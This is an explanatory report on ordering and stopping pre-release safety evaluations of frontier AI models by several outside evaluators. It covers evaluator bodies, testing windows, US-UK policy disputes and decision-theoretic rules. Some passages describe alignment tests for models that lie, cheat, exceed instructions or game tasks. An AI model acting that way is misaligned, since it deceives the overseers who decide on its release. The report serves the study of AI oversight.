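# Ordering and stopping evaluations of a frontier AI model by several independent evaluators

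## Who tests a frontier model before release, and what the tests decide

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Before releasing one, a company tests it and often lets outside government institutes, non-profit research groups and commercial firms test it too. The testers look for ways the model could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or doing things nobody asked it to do. The company reads their reports and decides whether to release the model.

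Outside testing takes money and scarce expertise, and it delays release. Someone therefore has to decide which organisation to bring in first, how long it should work, and when another round of testing is no longer worthwhile. These decisions depend on whether the organisations have an incentive to test thoroughly and report truthfully, and on how much their tests overlap. Most of the theory comes from statisticians and economists, who studied similar problems long before there were AI models to test.

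In this report, an evaluator is an outside body that tests a model and reports on it. The developer is the company that built the model and wants to release it. The decision-maker is whoever reads the reports and decides whether to release the model, which today is usually the developer.

### The evaluators and their tests

Two of the best-known evaluators belong to governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that AISI was testing Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026. AISI argues that a state body can bring national-security expertise that other evaluators lack.

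The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump then signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Indian Defense News, *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*, 2026). The centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now has the new name. Documents from before the change, including most of the test reports discussed below, use CAISI.

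CAISI's remit covers what NIST calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the centre has agreements with five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) and had run more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed the last three agreements. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a federal loan and puts the total at $15 million, with the British budget almost six times as large. Both sets of figures imply a British budget of $80 to $90 million.

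Among the private evaluators, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well a model works on its own over long tasks and how much AI research it could do. SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests knowledge and skills in biology. Apollo Research looks for deception and for signs that a model pursues aims of its own. Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company. Some outside testers are not fully independent of the developer. The AI Red Team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent several weeks attacking GPT-5 before its release.

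The tests fall into three broad kinds. In a capability test, the evaluator gives the model tasks, such as a series of hacking exercises, and measures how far it gets. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. In a safeguard test, the evaluator leaves the model's protections in place and tries to persuade or trick it into giving help that they should block. In an alignment test, the evaluator puts the model in a situation where it could lie, cheat or exceed its instructions, and observes whether it does. Some evaluators also examine a developer's safety procedures, which is closer to auditing in the ordinary sense.

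No single kind of test result is enough to determine whether a model is dangerous. A model that can find and exploit a flaw in banking software is a grave risk if anyone can direct it to do so, but a much smaller one if its safeguards hold and only vetted security teams can use it without them. A high score on a capability test is therefore worrying only if the safeguards are weak or too many people can use the model without them, and an evaluator who tests only capabilities or only safeguards cannot judge the overall risk.

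The evaluators' remits also overlap. SecureBio and CAISI both test for biological risk, and the two government centres, AISI and CAISI, have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing. Transformer found that the published reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of the American work, since developers choose what to publish and CAISI can test in classified settings. But outsiders have little other evidence, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own model assessments in June 2026.

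### What the decision-maker can do with a report

With each new model, developers publish a summary of test results, usually called a "system card". By then they have already chosen among what are broadly four options: release the model, release it with restrictions, fix any problems and test again, or hold the model back.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). More routinely, developers fix a model and test it again. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the work to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before anyone decides on release.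 Each fix produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model at one point in its training), and the reports on the old checkpoint apply to the new one only to the extent that the fix left the rest of the model unchanged.

In OpenAI's account, public release is also the last of several stages. The company distinguishes research, internal deployment (in which its own staff use the model for practical work) and external deployment, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These reviewers all belong to OpenAI or the foundation above it, and outside evaluators can inform the decision but have no vote in it.

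Governments have occasionally made the release decision instead of the developer. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. By Transformer's account, the government's own evaluator, CAISI, had little influence. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, but a contest among senior officials and business leaders decided the outcome. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

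### Two errors and three numbers

Reports range from a page of scores to a long narrative, but for reasoning about decisions it helps to sort them into two kinds. A flag is a report of a problem serious enough to delay or restrict the model's release, and a clean report means the evaluator found no such problem.

The decision-maker can err by releasing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. Releasing a dangerous model may lead to a cyberattack or worse, and much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. If a safe model is held back, the developer loses revenue and its position against competitors, and everyone else goes without the model's benefits in the meantime.

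Two properties of the evaluator determine how well its report guards against these errors. Sensitivity is the probability that the evaluator flags a dangerous model, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a safe one. An evaluator can raise its sensitivity by flagging models on weaker evidence, but this also raises its false-alarm rate. Better tests or more time can improve one without worsening the other.

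These two numbers determine the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a report is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. For a flag, the ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. For a clean report, it is the probability of missing a dangerous model divided by the probability of clearing a safe one. A report with a ratio of 1 gives no information about whether the model is dangerous.

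In a hypothetical example, an evaluator with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% tests 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous.

| Report | Dangerous models (100) | Safe models (900) | Likelihood ratio | Dangerous share among models with this report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 | 90 | 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 | 80 of 170, or 47% |
| Clean report | 20 | 810 | 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22 | 20 of 830, or 2.4% |

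Under Bayes' theorem, the odds after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds of danger were 1 to 9 before the test. A flag multiplies them by 8, which makes them 8 to 9, or the 47% in the table. More than half of the flagged models are safe, even though the evaluator is right far more often than it is wrong, because safe models are so much more common in this example that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the dangerous models flagged correctly.

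Whether 2.4% is low enough to release depends on the losses from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *D* the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *H* the loss from holding a safe one. The expected loss is *pD* from releasing and (1 − *p*)*H* from holding, so releasing is better when *p* is below *H*/(*H* + *D*). If *D* is 20 times *H*, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and one clean report is enough. If *D* is 99 times *H*, the threshold is 1%, and 2.4% is too high. The decision-maker then has to hold the model, restrict it to reduce *D*, or get more evidence.

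The quality of the test matters just as much. Suppose the evaluator has so little time that its sensitivity drops to 40% while its false-alarm rate stays at 10%. A clean report would look like any other, but its likelihood ratio would be 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. It would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 6.9%, which is still above both thresholds.

The sensitivity and false-alarm rate of real evaluators are not known. Estimating sensitivity would require a stock of models known to be dangerous, to see how many the evaluator catches, and estimating the false-alarm rate would require a similar stock of safe models. Neither stock exists at any useful size. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which the tests took place. He still thinks they give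 fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for the sake of some long-term goal. In the terms used here, he claims a likelihood ratio well away from 1 for that danger and admits that he does not know the ratio for many others.

### How long evaluators get

Access time can be documented, and it directly affects sensitivity. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, published on Substack, compiles disclosures from system cards and METR's reports. The author prepared it with help from Anthropic's Claude, spot-checked it, and advises readers who need certainty to consult the originals. The entry for GPT-6 Astra below comes instead from SecureBio's disclosure, which NPR reported.

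| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work; access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | less than a week each |
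| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days (5 agreed) |

miclchen included only models with a published figure and notes that many others went through outside testing of undisclosed length, so the table may not represent the industry. An evaluator that gets access a week before launch also has less than a week for testing, because it has to set up its tests and write up the results in that time. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini show that even the published numbers are only loosely consistent.

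AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that assessing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days. SecureBio had a fifth of that time for GPT-6 Astra and narrowed the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, attributed this to the companies' bargaining power, saying they can almost dictate the terms.

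The testing window for Claude Opus 4.6 was too short for the work Apollo needed to do. Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo judged that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. The missing assessment has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence either way. A decision-maker who reads it as "Apollo found nothing" wrongly applies the ratio for a clean report, 0.22. The system card did at least report that Apollo had declined, and why.

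Windows of this length are also too short for evaluators to work in sequence. Three evaluators working one after another for 20 business days each would need twelve weeks, but the longest recent window in miclchen's list, for GPT-5, was four weeks. So evaluators mostly work at the same time on overlapping questions, and none of them can build on what another has found. When they stop depends more on the developer's launch date than on what they have learned.

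### What binds anyone

A better arrangement would specify the order in which to call evaluators and a stopping rule, set in advance, for when to end testing and decide. Existing laws and commitments provide little guidance on either.

NPR reports that the European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers engage third-party evaluators. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives a minimum testing time. Its third appendix, as quoted by miclchen, gives this minimum as 20 business days for most systemic risks and testing methods. An evaluator can cite the minimum to argue that testing should not end yet, but it does not establish when the evidence is sufficient or which evaluator should go first.

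The American figure is nearly the same, but it is a maximum. An executive order of June 2026 allows developers to give the federal government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order expressly rules out reading it as a basis for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times's *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government does have other means of restricting models, as the export controls on Mythos and Fable show.

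Officials had finished the detailed testing framework under this order by the beginning of August. It may well contain rules about the sequence of tests or how much evidence is enough, but the public cannot check. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported in September that the framework was confidential, and that neither the administration nor the companies had to release results or even say whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say his company had submitted Astra.

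Bills in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405) address outside auditing of AI. NPR reported that no law yet mandates third-party evaluations and specifies how extensive they should be. That statement is safest to read as being about tests of a particular model before its release. Auditing a company is different from testing a model, and a requirement to hire an auditor would not by itself determine who tests a new model first or when the testing may end.

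The most recent commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads or senior executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Indian Defense News, the signatories agree to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent external assessments, and set up independent board committees that receive the audit reports and make sure the shortcomings are dealt with. The committees could matter because people other than the managers who want to launch would see the reports. Neither this account nor NPR's mentions any provision on the order of evaluations or when to stop them. NPR quotes the accord as calling for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company that hired just one would appear to satisfy it.

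The White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before the British institute does, Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. This informal request is the closest thing to a rule about the order of testing. Officials said they wanted to secure American systems first, which is a separate concern from finding the order of tests that would reveal the most about a model.

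## In what order to call in the evaluators

When evaluators work one after another, their order matters because an early flag can save the cost of the remaining tests. In the simplest case, the decision-maker knows what each evaluator costs and how likely it is to flag the model. The first flag ends the process, because the decision-maker then holds the model back and needs no further reports. The tests are also independent, so a clean report from one evaluator doesn't change the chance that another will flag the model.

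Under these assumptions, the order affects only how much the decision-maker spends to reach the verdict, not the verdict itself. If any evaluator on the list would flag the model, the decision-maker will get a flag whatever the order.

### The cost-to-probability rule

Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 are next to each other in the queue, cost *c*₁ and *c*₂, and flag the model with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. If evaluator 1 goes first, the decision-maker always pays *c*₁ but pays *c*₂ only after a clean report, so the expected cost is *c*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*c*₂. In the opposite order, the expected cost is *c*₂ + (1 − *q*₂)*c*₁. Evaluator 1 should therefore go first when *c*₁/*q*₁ is smaller than *c*₂/*q*₂.

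Swapping two neighbouring evaluators doesn't affect the expected cost of the rest of the queue. Those ahead of the pair have already reported, and the decision-maker reaches those behind it only if both neighbours return clean reports, which is equally likely in either order. If the queue isn't in ascending order of cost divided by the probability of finding a problem, swapping some pair of neighbours lowers the expected cost. Repeating such swaps until none lowers it further gives the queue with the lowest expected cost.

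*Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for a doctor searching for the cause of a patient's pain. The inequality is the same, even though only one of the doctor's candidate causes can be true, whereas two evaluators can both find something. Matula (1964) reports that the statistician David Blackwell already knew the rule.

Here is an example with three evaluators.

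| Evaluator | Cost | Probability of a flag | Cost divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 0.30 | 13.3 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 20 |

The rule gives the order A, B, C. The decision-maker always pays 1 for A. They call in B only if A's report is clean, which happens 90% of the time, so B adds 3.6 to the expected cost. They call in C only if both earlier reports are clean, which happens 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), so C adds 1.26. The expected total is 5.86, compared with 6.23 for the reverse order and 7 for running all three regardless of the results. Most of the saving in this example therefore comes from stopping at the first flag, and a good order adds a little more.

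The rule can misrank real evaluators because the probability of a flag includes false alarms. The evaluator in the earlier table of 1,000 models flags 17% of them, and more than half of those are safe. An evaluator that flagged half of all models at random would rank ahead of it at the same price, even though the random flags carry no information. The decision-maker should count only flags that a check would confirm, and add the price of the check to the evaluator's cost.

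A test's chance of raising a flag also depends on its budget. AISI has warned that tests with a small computing budget can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose doubling C's budget from 2 to 4 raised its chance of a flag from 0.10 to 0.35. Its ratio of cost to probability would fall from 20 to 11.4, moving it ahead of B. A decision-maker who considers only the cheapest version of each test may therefore call in the evaluators in the wrong order.

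### When evaluators find the same things

It is plausible that two evaluators' results are independent if one tests for help with biological weapons and the other for deception, but not if both look for the same danger. If the evaluator from the earlier table clears a model, the probability that the model is dangerous drops from 10% to 2.4%. The chance that a second, equally good evaluator flags it then drops from 17% to about 12%, even if the two make their mistakes independently.

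Overlap between evaluators can change both the best order and the list of evaluators to call, and the simple ratios in the table do not reveal either change. Suppose, in an extreme case, that B finds everything A finds, while C remains independent. The order A, B, C costs 1 for A, 3.6 for B and 1.4 for C (which works only in the 70% of cases where B finds nothing), or 6.0 in total. Dropping A and calling B, then C, flags exactly the same models and costs 4 + 0.7 × 2, or 5.4.

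A has some use because it sometimes makes the more expensive B unnecessary. If there is a problem to find, starting with A costs slightly less on average, at 4.30 against 4.38. But in 63% of cases nobody finds anything, and the decision-maker then pays 7 instead of 6. Running A first would be worthwhile only if A cost less than 0.4, which is the 10% chance that A flags the model multiplied by the cost of B.

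To use this reasoning, a decision-maker needs to know how far the evaluators' findings overlap, which is hard to measure. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (Chen and Al Kontar, 2025) studies a manufacturer who has to learn the overlap while testing. A bolt that passes a cheap dye inspection for cracks may not be worth an ultrasonic scan, but the manufacturer can only discover this by running both tests on many bolts. Earlier results determine which tests the manufacturer skips, so the gaps this leaves in the data are not random, and estimates that ignore this can be biased.

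The gaps make learning slower. Chen and Al Kontar measure the total loss over *T* items, compared with a manufacturer who knew the correlations from the start. They prove that in the worst case this loss grows at least as fast as *T*^(2/3), whereas in standard problems of this type it grows as √*T*. The simple plan of running every test on the first batch of items, then settling on a shorter list, comes close to the best possible rate.

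For AI models, this is an argument for running the full set of evaluators on some releases even when part of the work looks redundant. But the theory assumes a long stream of similar items. Frontier models are few, and two evaluators that overlapped on last year's models may not overlap on this year's.

### Pandora's box

A related problem in economics is Pandora's box, which Martin Weitzman formulated in 1979. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each costs a known amount to open and contains a value of which the searcher knows only the probability distribution. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps the best value found. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) analyses a version in which low values are good, as with prices, and the searcher wants to minimise the price paid plus the cost of opening boxes.

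Weitzman's solution gives each box one number, its reservation value σ. This is the price in hand at which opening the box would only just be worthwhile. If *v* is the price inside and *c* the opening cost, σ solves

E[max(σ − *v*, 0)] = *c*.

The left side is the expected saving, which cannot be negative because a searcher who finds a higher price keeps the old one. The searcher opens the boxes in ascending order of σ and stops when the best price so far is below the next box's σ.

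Suppose that visiting a shop costs 1. Shop X charges 10 or 20 with equal probability, and shop Z always charges 13. For X, ½(σ − 10) = 1, so σ is 12. For Z, σ − 13 = 1, so σ is 14. The searcher starts with X because its σ is lower, even though its average price of 15 is higher than Z's. X may charge only 10, and if it charges 20, the searcher can still buy from Z. This plan costs 13 on average, including visits, while the best plan that starts with Z costs 13.5.

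Weitzman's searcher wants to find the best of several options and keep it. A decision-maker who tests a model wants to know whether that one model has a fault, so there is no best evaluator's report to keep. The two problems coincide in one special case. Suppose each box contains a price of 0 with probability *q* and an infinite price otherwise, and a price of 0 stands for a flag. The expected saving is then *q*σ, and setting it equal to *c* gives σ = *c*/*q*, so Weitzman's rule becomes the cost-to-probability rule.

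Weitzman's rule is optimal if the boxes are independent. If they are correlated, opening one box also gives information about the boxes that are still closed. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations*, explain why finding the best order is then much harder. The searcher has to balance finding a good value quickly against learning which other boxes are promising. The best next box can depend on every value seen so far, so a complete plan is a branching tree that may be too large to write down.

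They also show that the problem is essentially as hard as the well-known computer science problem of identifying which of *m* equally likely hypotheses is true with as few tests as possible. Here, a hypothesis is a complete list of what all the boxes contain. With ten evaluators who each either flag or clear a model, there are up to 1,024 such lists. Their fast algorithms guarantee a cost of at most the optimum times a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of *m*. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a constant factor.

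The search is harder still if the searcher has to learn the correlations from past cases. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the contents of the first few boxes might encode the location of the only box with a low price. Someone who knew the code would find that box almost at once, but no practical number of past cases would reveal the code. The paper therefore compares its method only with the best plan that fixes the order in advance and uses results as they come in to decide when to stop. The method costs at most 9.22 times as much as that plan.

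Gergatsouli and Tzamos reduced the factor to 4.428 with a small change to Weitzman's rule. After each box, the searcher recalculates the remaining reservation values, given that the search has not yet ended. If the searcher instead recalculates them using the exact value in each opened box, the proven factor is 5.828. These are worst-case limits, and typical performance may be much better.

The result closest to the evaluator problem concerns boxes that contain either 0 or infinity. Always opening the box with the lowest cost per unit of updated probability of finding a 0 costs at most four times the optimum. In the example where B finds everything A finds, this method still starts with A. After a clean report from A, B has a 22% chance of raising a flag. Its ratio of cost to probability is 18, slightly lower than C's 20, so the method calls B next. It spends 6.0 in total, 11% more than the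 optimal 5.4. The factor of four assumes that some box contains a 0, meaning that at least one evaluator would raise a flag. If every evaluator would clear the model, the decision-maker pays for the whole list in any order, and only removing redundant evaluators saves money.

### An evaluator who can settle the question

A flag often leaves the decision-maker unsure, so it may not end the process as assumed. *Choosing a consultant in a dynamic investment problem* (Cornfeld, Lehrer and Solan, 2024) analyses this situation for an investor who must choose between two projects, only one of which will pay off. Before choosing, she can consult any of several consultants as often as she likes, for a fixed fee each time. She updates her belief using the likelihood ratio of each answer. The two projects correspond to releasing a model and holding it back.

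In one of their examples, the fee is 1% of the gain from a correct choice. Consultant 1 always gives an answer and is right 80% of the time. Consultant 2 is right 62.5% of the time, wrong 3.5% of the time, and otherwise gives no answer. If the initial probability of danger is 5%, the investor should start with consultant 1. A reassuring answer lowers the probability to 1.3%, and she stops. A warning raises it to 17%, and she should then turn to consultant 2. If the initial probability is 10%, she should start with consultant 2. No fixed order is right for both cases, because the best consultant to ask next depends on what the investor already believes.

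Their main theorem concerns a "revealing" consultant, whose answer has some chance of settling the matter with certainty, whichever project is good. If no other consultant can do this, then for every starting belief there is a fee low enough that every optimal strategy includes the revealing one. This is because advice from the others always leaves some doubt, and reducing that doubt further takes more and more consultations. Someone who relies on the revealing consultant alone expects to pay the fee divided by the chance of a revealing answer, or 20 fees if that chance is 5%. The theorem does not require the revealing consultant to go first, and it gives no general figure for how low the fee must be.

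An AI evaluator can sometimes prove that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. A model that carries out a complete attack on a realistic test network has shown that it can, whereas one that fails might have succeeded with a larger budget or a better harness (the software around the model during a test). Cornfeld and colleagues' definition requires answers that can prove either state, so their theorem does not directly cover such tests. The investor example still supports including an evaluator who rarely finds anything but whose findings are conclusive. It gives less support to hiring the same evaluator repeatedly, because the investor gets independent evidence from each consultation, while an evaluator who repeats the same tests on the same model mostly gets the same results.

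### One after another or all at once

The calculations so far include money but not time. If the evaluators work in parallel, there is no order to choose, and the decision-maker pays for every test but gets all the reports sooner. Suppose A, B and C are again independent and each needs one round of equal length. The next table adds a cost for each round of delay to the release.

| Arrangement | Expected testing cost | Expected rounds | Total if a round of delay costs 0.2 | Total if it costs 0.8 | Total if it costs 2 |
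|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 5.86 | 2.53 | 6.37 | 7.88 | 10.92 |
| B, then A and C together | 6.10 | 1.70 | 6.44 | 7.46 | 9.50 |
| All three at once | 7.00 | 1.00 | 7.20 | 7.80 | 9.00 |

Calling in the evaluators one at a time is cheapest when a round of delay costs less than about 0.29, and running them all at once is cheapest above about 1.29. In between, the decision-maker should start with B. A has the better ratio of cost to probability, but B is the most likely to end the process, which matters more when delay is costly.

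A month's delay to a flagship model probably costs its developer much more than an evaluator's fee, so a developer deciding for itself will usually choose parallel testing. If the launch date is fixed, this need not be bad for safety, because parallel testing gives each evaluator the whole window instead of a share of it. Testing in sequence, however, lets later evaluators build on earlier findings, though an evaluator who knows that others have already looked, or will look later, may work less hard.

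Orders are harder to compare if the developer can fix the model and resubmit it, because a flag then no longer ends the process. How much extra evaluation this requires depends on which earlier reports still apply to the new checkpoint.

Suppose first that each fix affects only the problem that the evaluator flagged, and that every new attempt carries the same risk of a flag as the last. Each evaluator then repeats its test until the report is clean, without making the others start again. The expected total is 1/0.9 + 4/0.7 + 2/0.9, or 9.05, in any order, so following the cost-to-probability rule saves nothing.

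Now suppose that every fix changes the model so much that all earlier clean reports lapse. Testing then restarts from the beginning, and each pass has a 56.7% chance of ending with three clean reports. The expected total cost is 5.86/0.567, or 10.3, in the order A, B, C, and 11.0 in the order C, B, A. The same rule applies, but the order now affects the cost more than before.

Whether an earlier test remains valid after a fix depends on what the developer changed. If the developer repairs a filter outside the model, an earlier test of the model's capabilities without that filter should still be valid. If the developer retrains the model, that test is in doubt too. This is a reason to test capabilities early and safeguards late, since developers can adjust safeguards up to the last moment without changing the model.

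Further training can also make an early report obsolete, even when nobody set out to fix anything. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview about a month after launch. The newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Anyone relying on the test of the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the model.

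### The dispute over who tests first

In April 2024, the American and British governments' AI institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the voluntary scheme in that month's American executive order as an exclusive preview for the US government, ahead of any other "trusted partner", with a classified threshold for which models it covers.

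On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations without giving AISI access beforehand. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had no part in the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Accounts of the reason differ. Mint quotes the company as saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", whereas Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. At about the same time, AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

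Politico revealed the White House's request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Besides the aim of securing American systems first, a senior official cited the developers' nationality: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If that was the policy, AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra suggests it sometimes delayed British access without preventing it.

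The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before the news broke. If AISI had not seen them by the launch, it could no longer test them before release. The full list of what it missed is not public. In January, a member of parliament asked which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models, and the government replied that it gives no running commentary on testing (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

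The companies had reasons to comply with an informal request. In June, the White House had asked OpenAI to stagger a release two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* links the change to lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who announced it in a speech the next day. He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. But according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before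 Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The security argument fits the cost-to-probability rule if cost includes the risk of sharing a model. Each additional organisation with early access to a powerful hacking tool could leak it, and American agencies may want time to repair their own systems first. If that risk is large enough, testing in the United States first could have the lower expected cost even if AISI is more likely to find a problem. The companies' nationality doesn't affect the cost of a test or its chance of finding a problem.

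The lack of time is a stronger objection to the request than the order itself. An assessment of 20 business days takes 28 calendar days, nearly all of a 30-day preview. If the launch date does not move, the second evaluator has two days left. AISI has a larger budget and a longer list of published findings, so its absence may well be the greatest loss. Joint testing of the kind the two institutes agreed on in 2024 would give both of them the full window, but it would also give the British access before American agencies had secured their systems, which the White House said it wanted to avoid.

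## When one evaluator has tested enough

An AI model may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, so an evaluator has to run many trials to report a reliable result and decide when it has run enough.

An evaluator that watches the results and stops once they look convincing will report wrong results more often. Statisticians have developed several stopping rules that avoid this problem. The rules differ mainly in how often the evaluator may look at the results and whether it must schedule those looks in advance.

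### How repeated looks cause errors

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is better at hacking than an older one already on the market. It gives both models the same series of tasks and records which one gets further on each. It flags the new model if the chance of it winning at least that many tasks would be below 5% were the two models equally good. If the evaluator checks the results only once, after 18 tasks, the new model needs at least 13 wins to be flagged. Equally good models would produce that result 4.8% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate.

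Now suppose the evaluator checks after every task and stops at the first result that passes the same 5% test.

| Result that triggers a flag | Chance of this result or better at a single look | Chance of a false alarm by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wins in 5 tasks | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 7 wins in 8 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 9 wins in 11 | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 10 wins in 13 | 4.6% | 7.9% |
| 12 wins in 16 | 3.8% | 8.8% |
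| 13 wins in 18 | 4.8% | 9.9% |

Each look on its own meets the 5% standard, but by the 18th task the overall false-alarm rate has doubled. The evaluator looks many times and stops at the new model's first lucky streak, before later results can offset it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator that never stops looking is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

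Stopping early can also hide a danger. A model that misbehaves in 10% of trials has a 35% chance of getting through the first ten without an incident, so an evaluator in a hurry to clear the model might stop there and miss the problem.

### Wald's two thresholds

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop testing in the 1940s, for quality control in manufacturing. In his sequential probability ratio test, the evaluator first writes down how probable each result would be from a safe model and from a dangerous one. After each trial, it divides the result's probability under the dangerous model by its probability under the safe one, and multiplies a running likelihood ratio by the answer. It flags the model when the ratio reaches an upper threshold, clears it when the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise runs another trial.

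The thresholds follow from the error rates the evaluator is willing to accept. For a sensitivity *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, they are approximately

upper = *s*/*f*, lower = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*).

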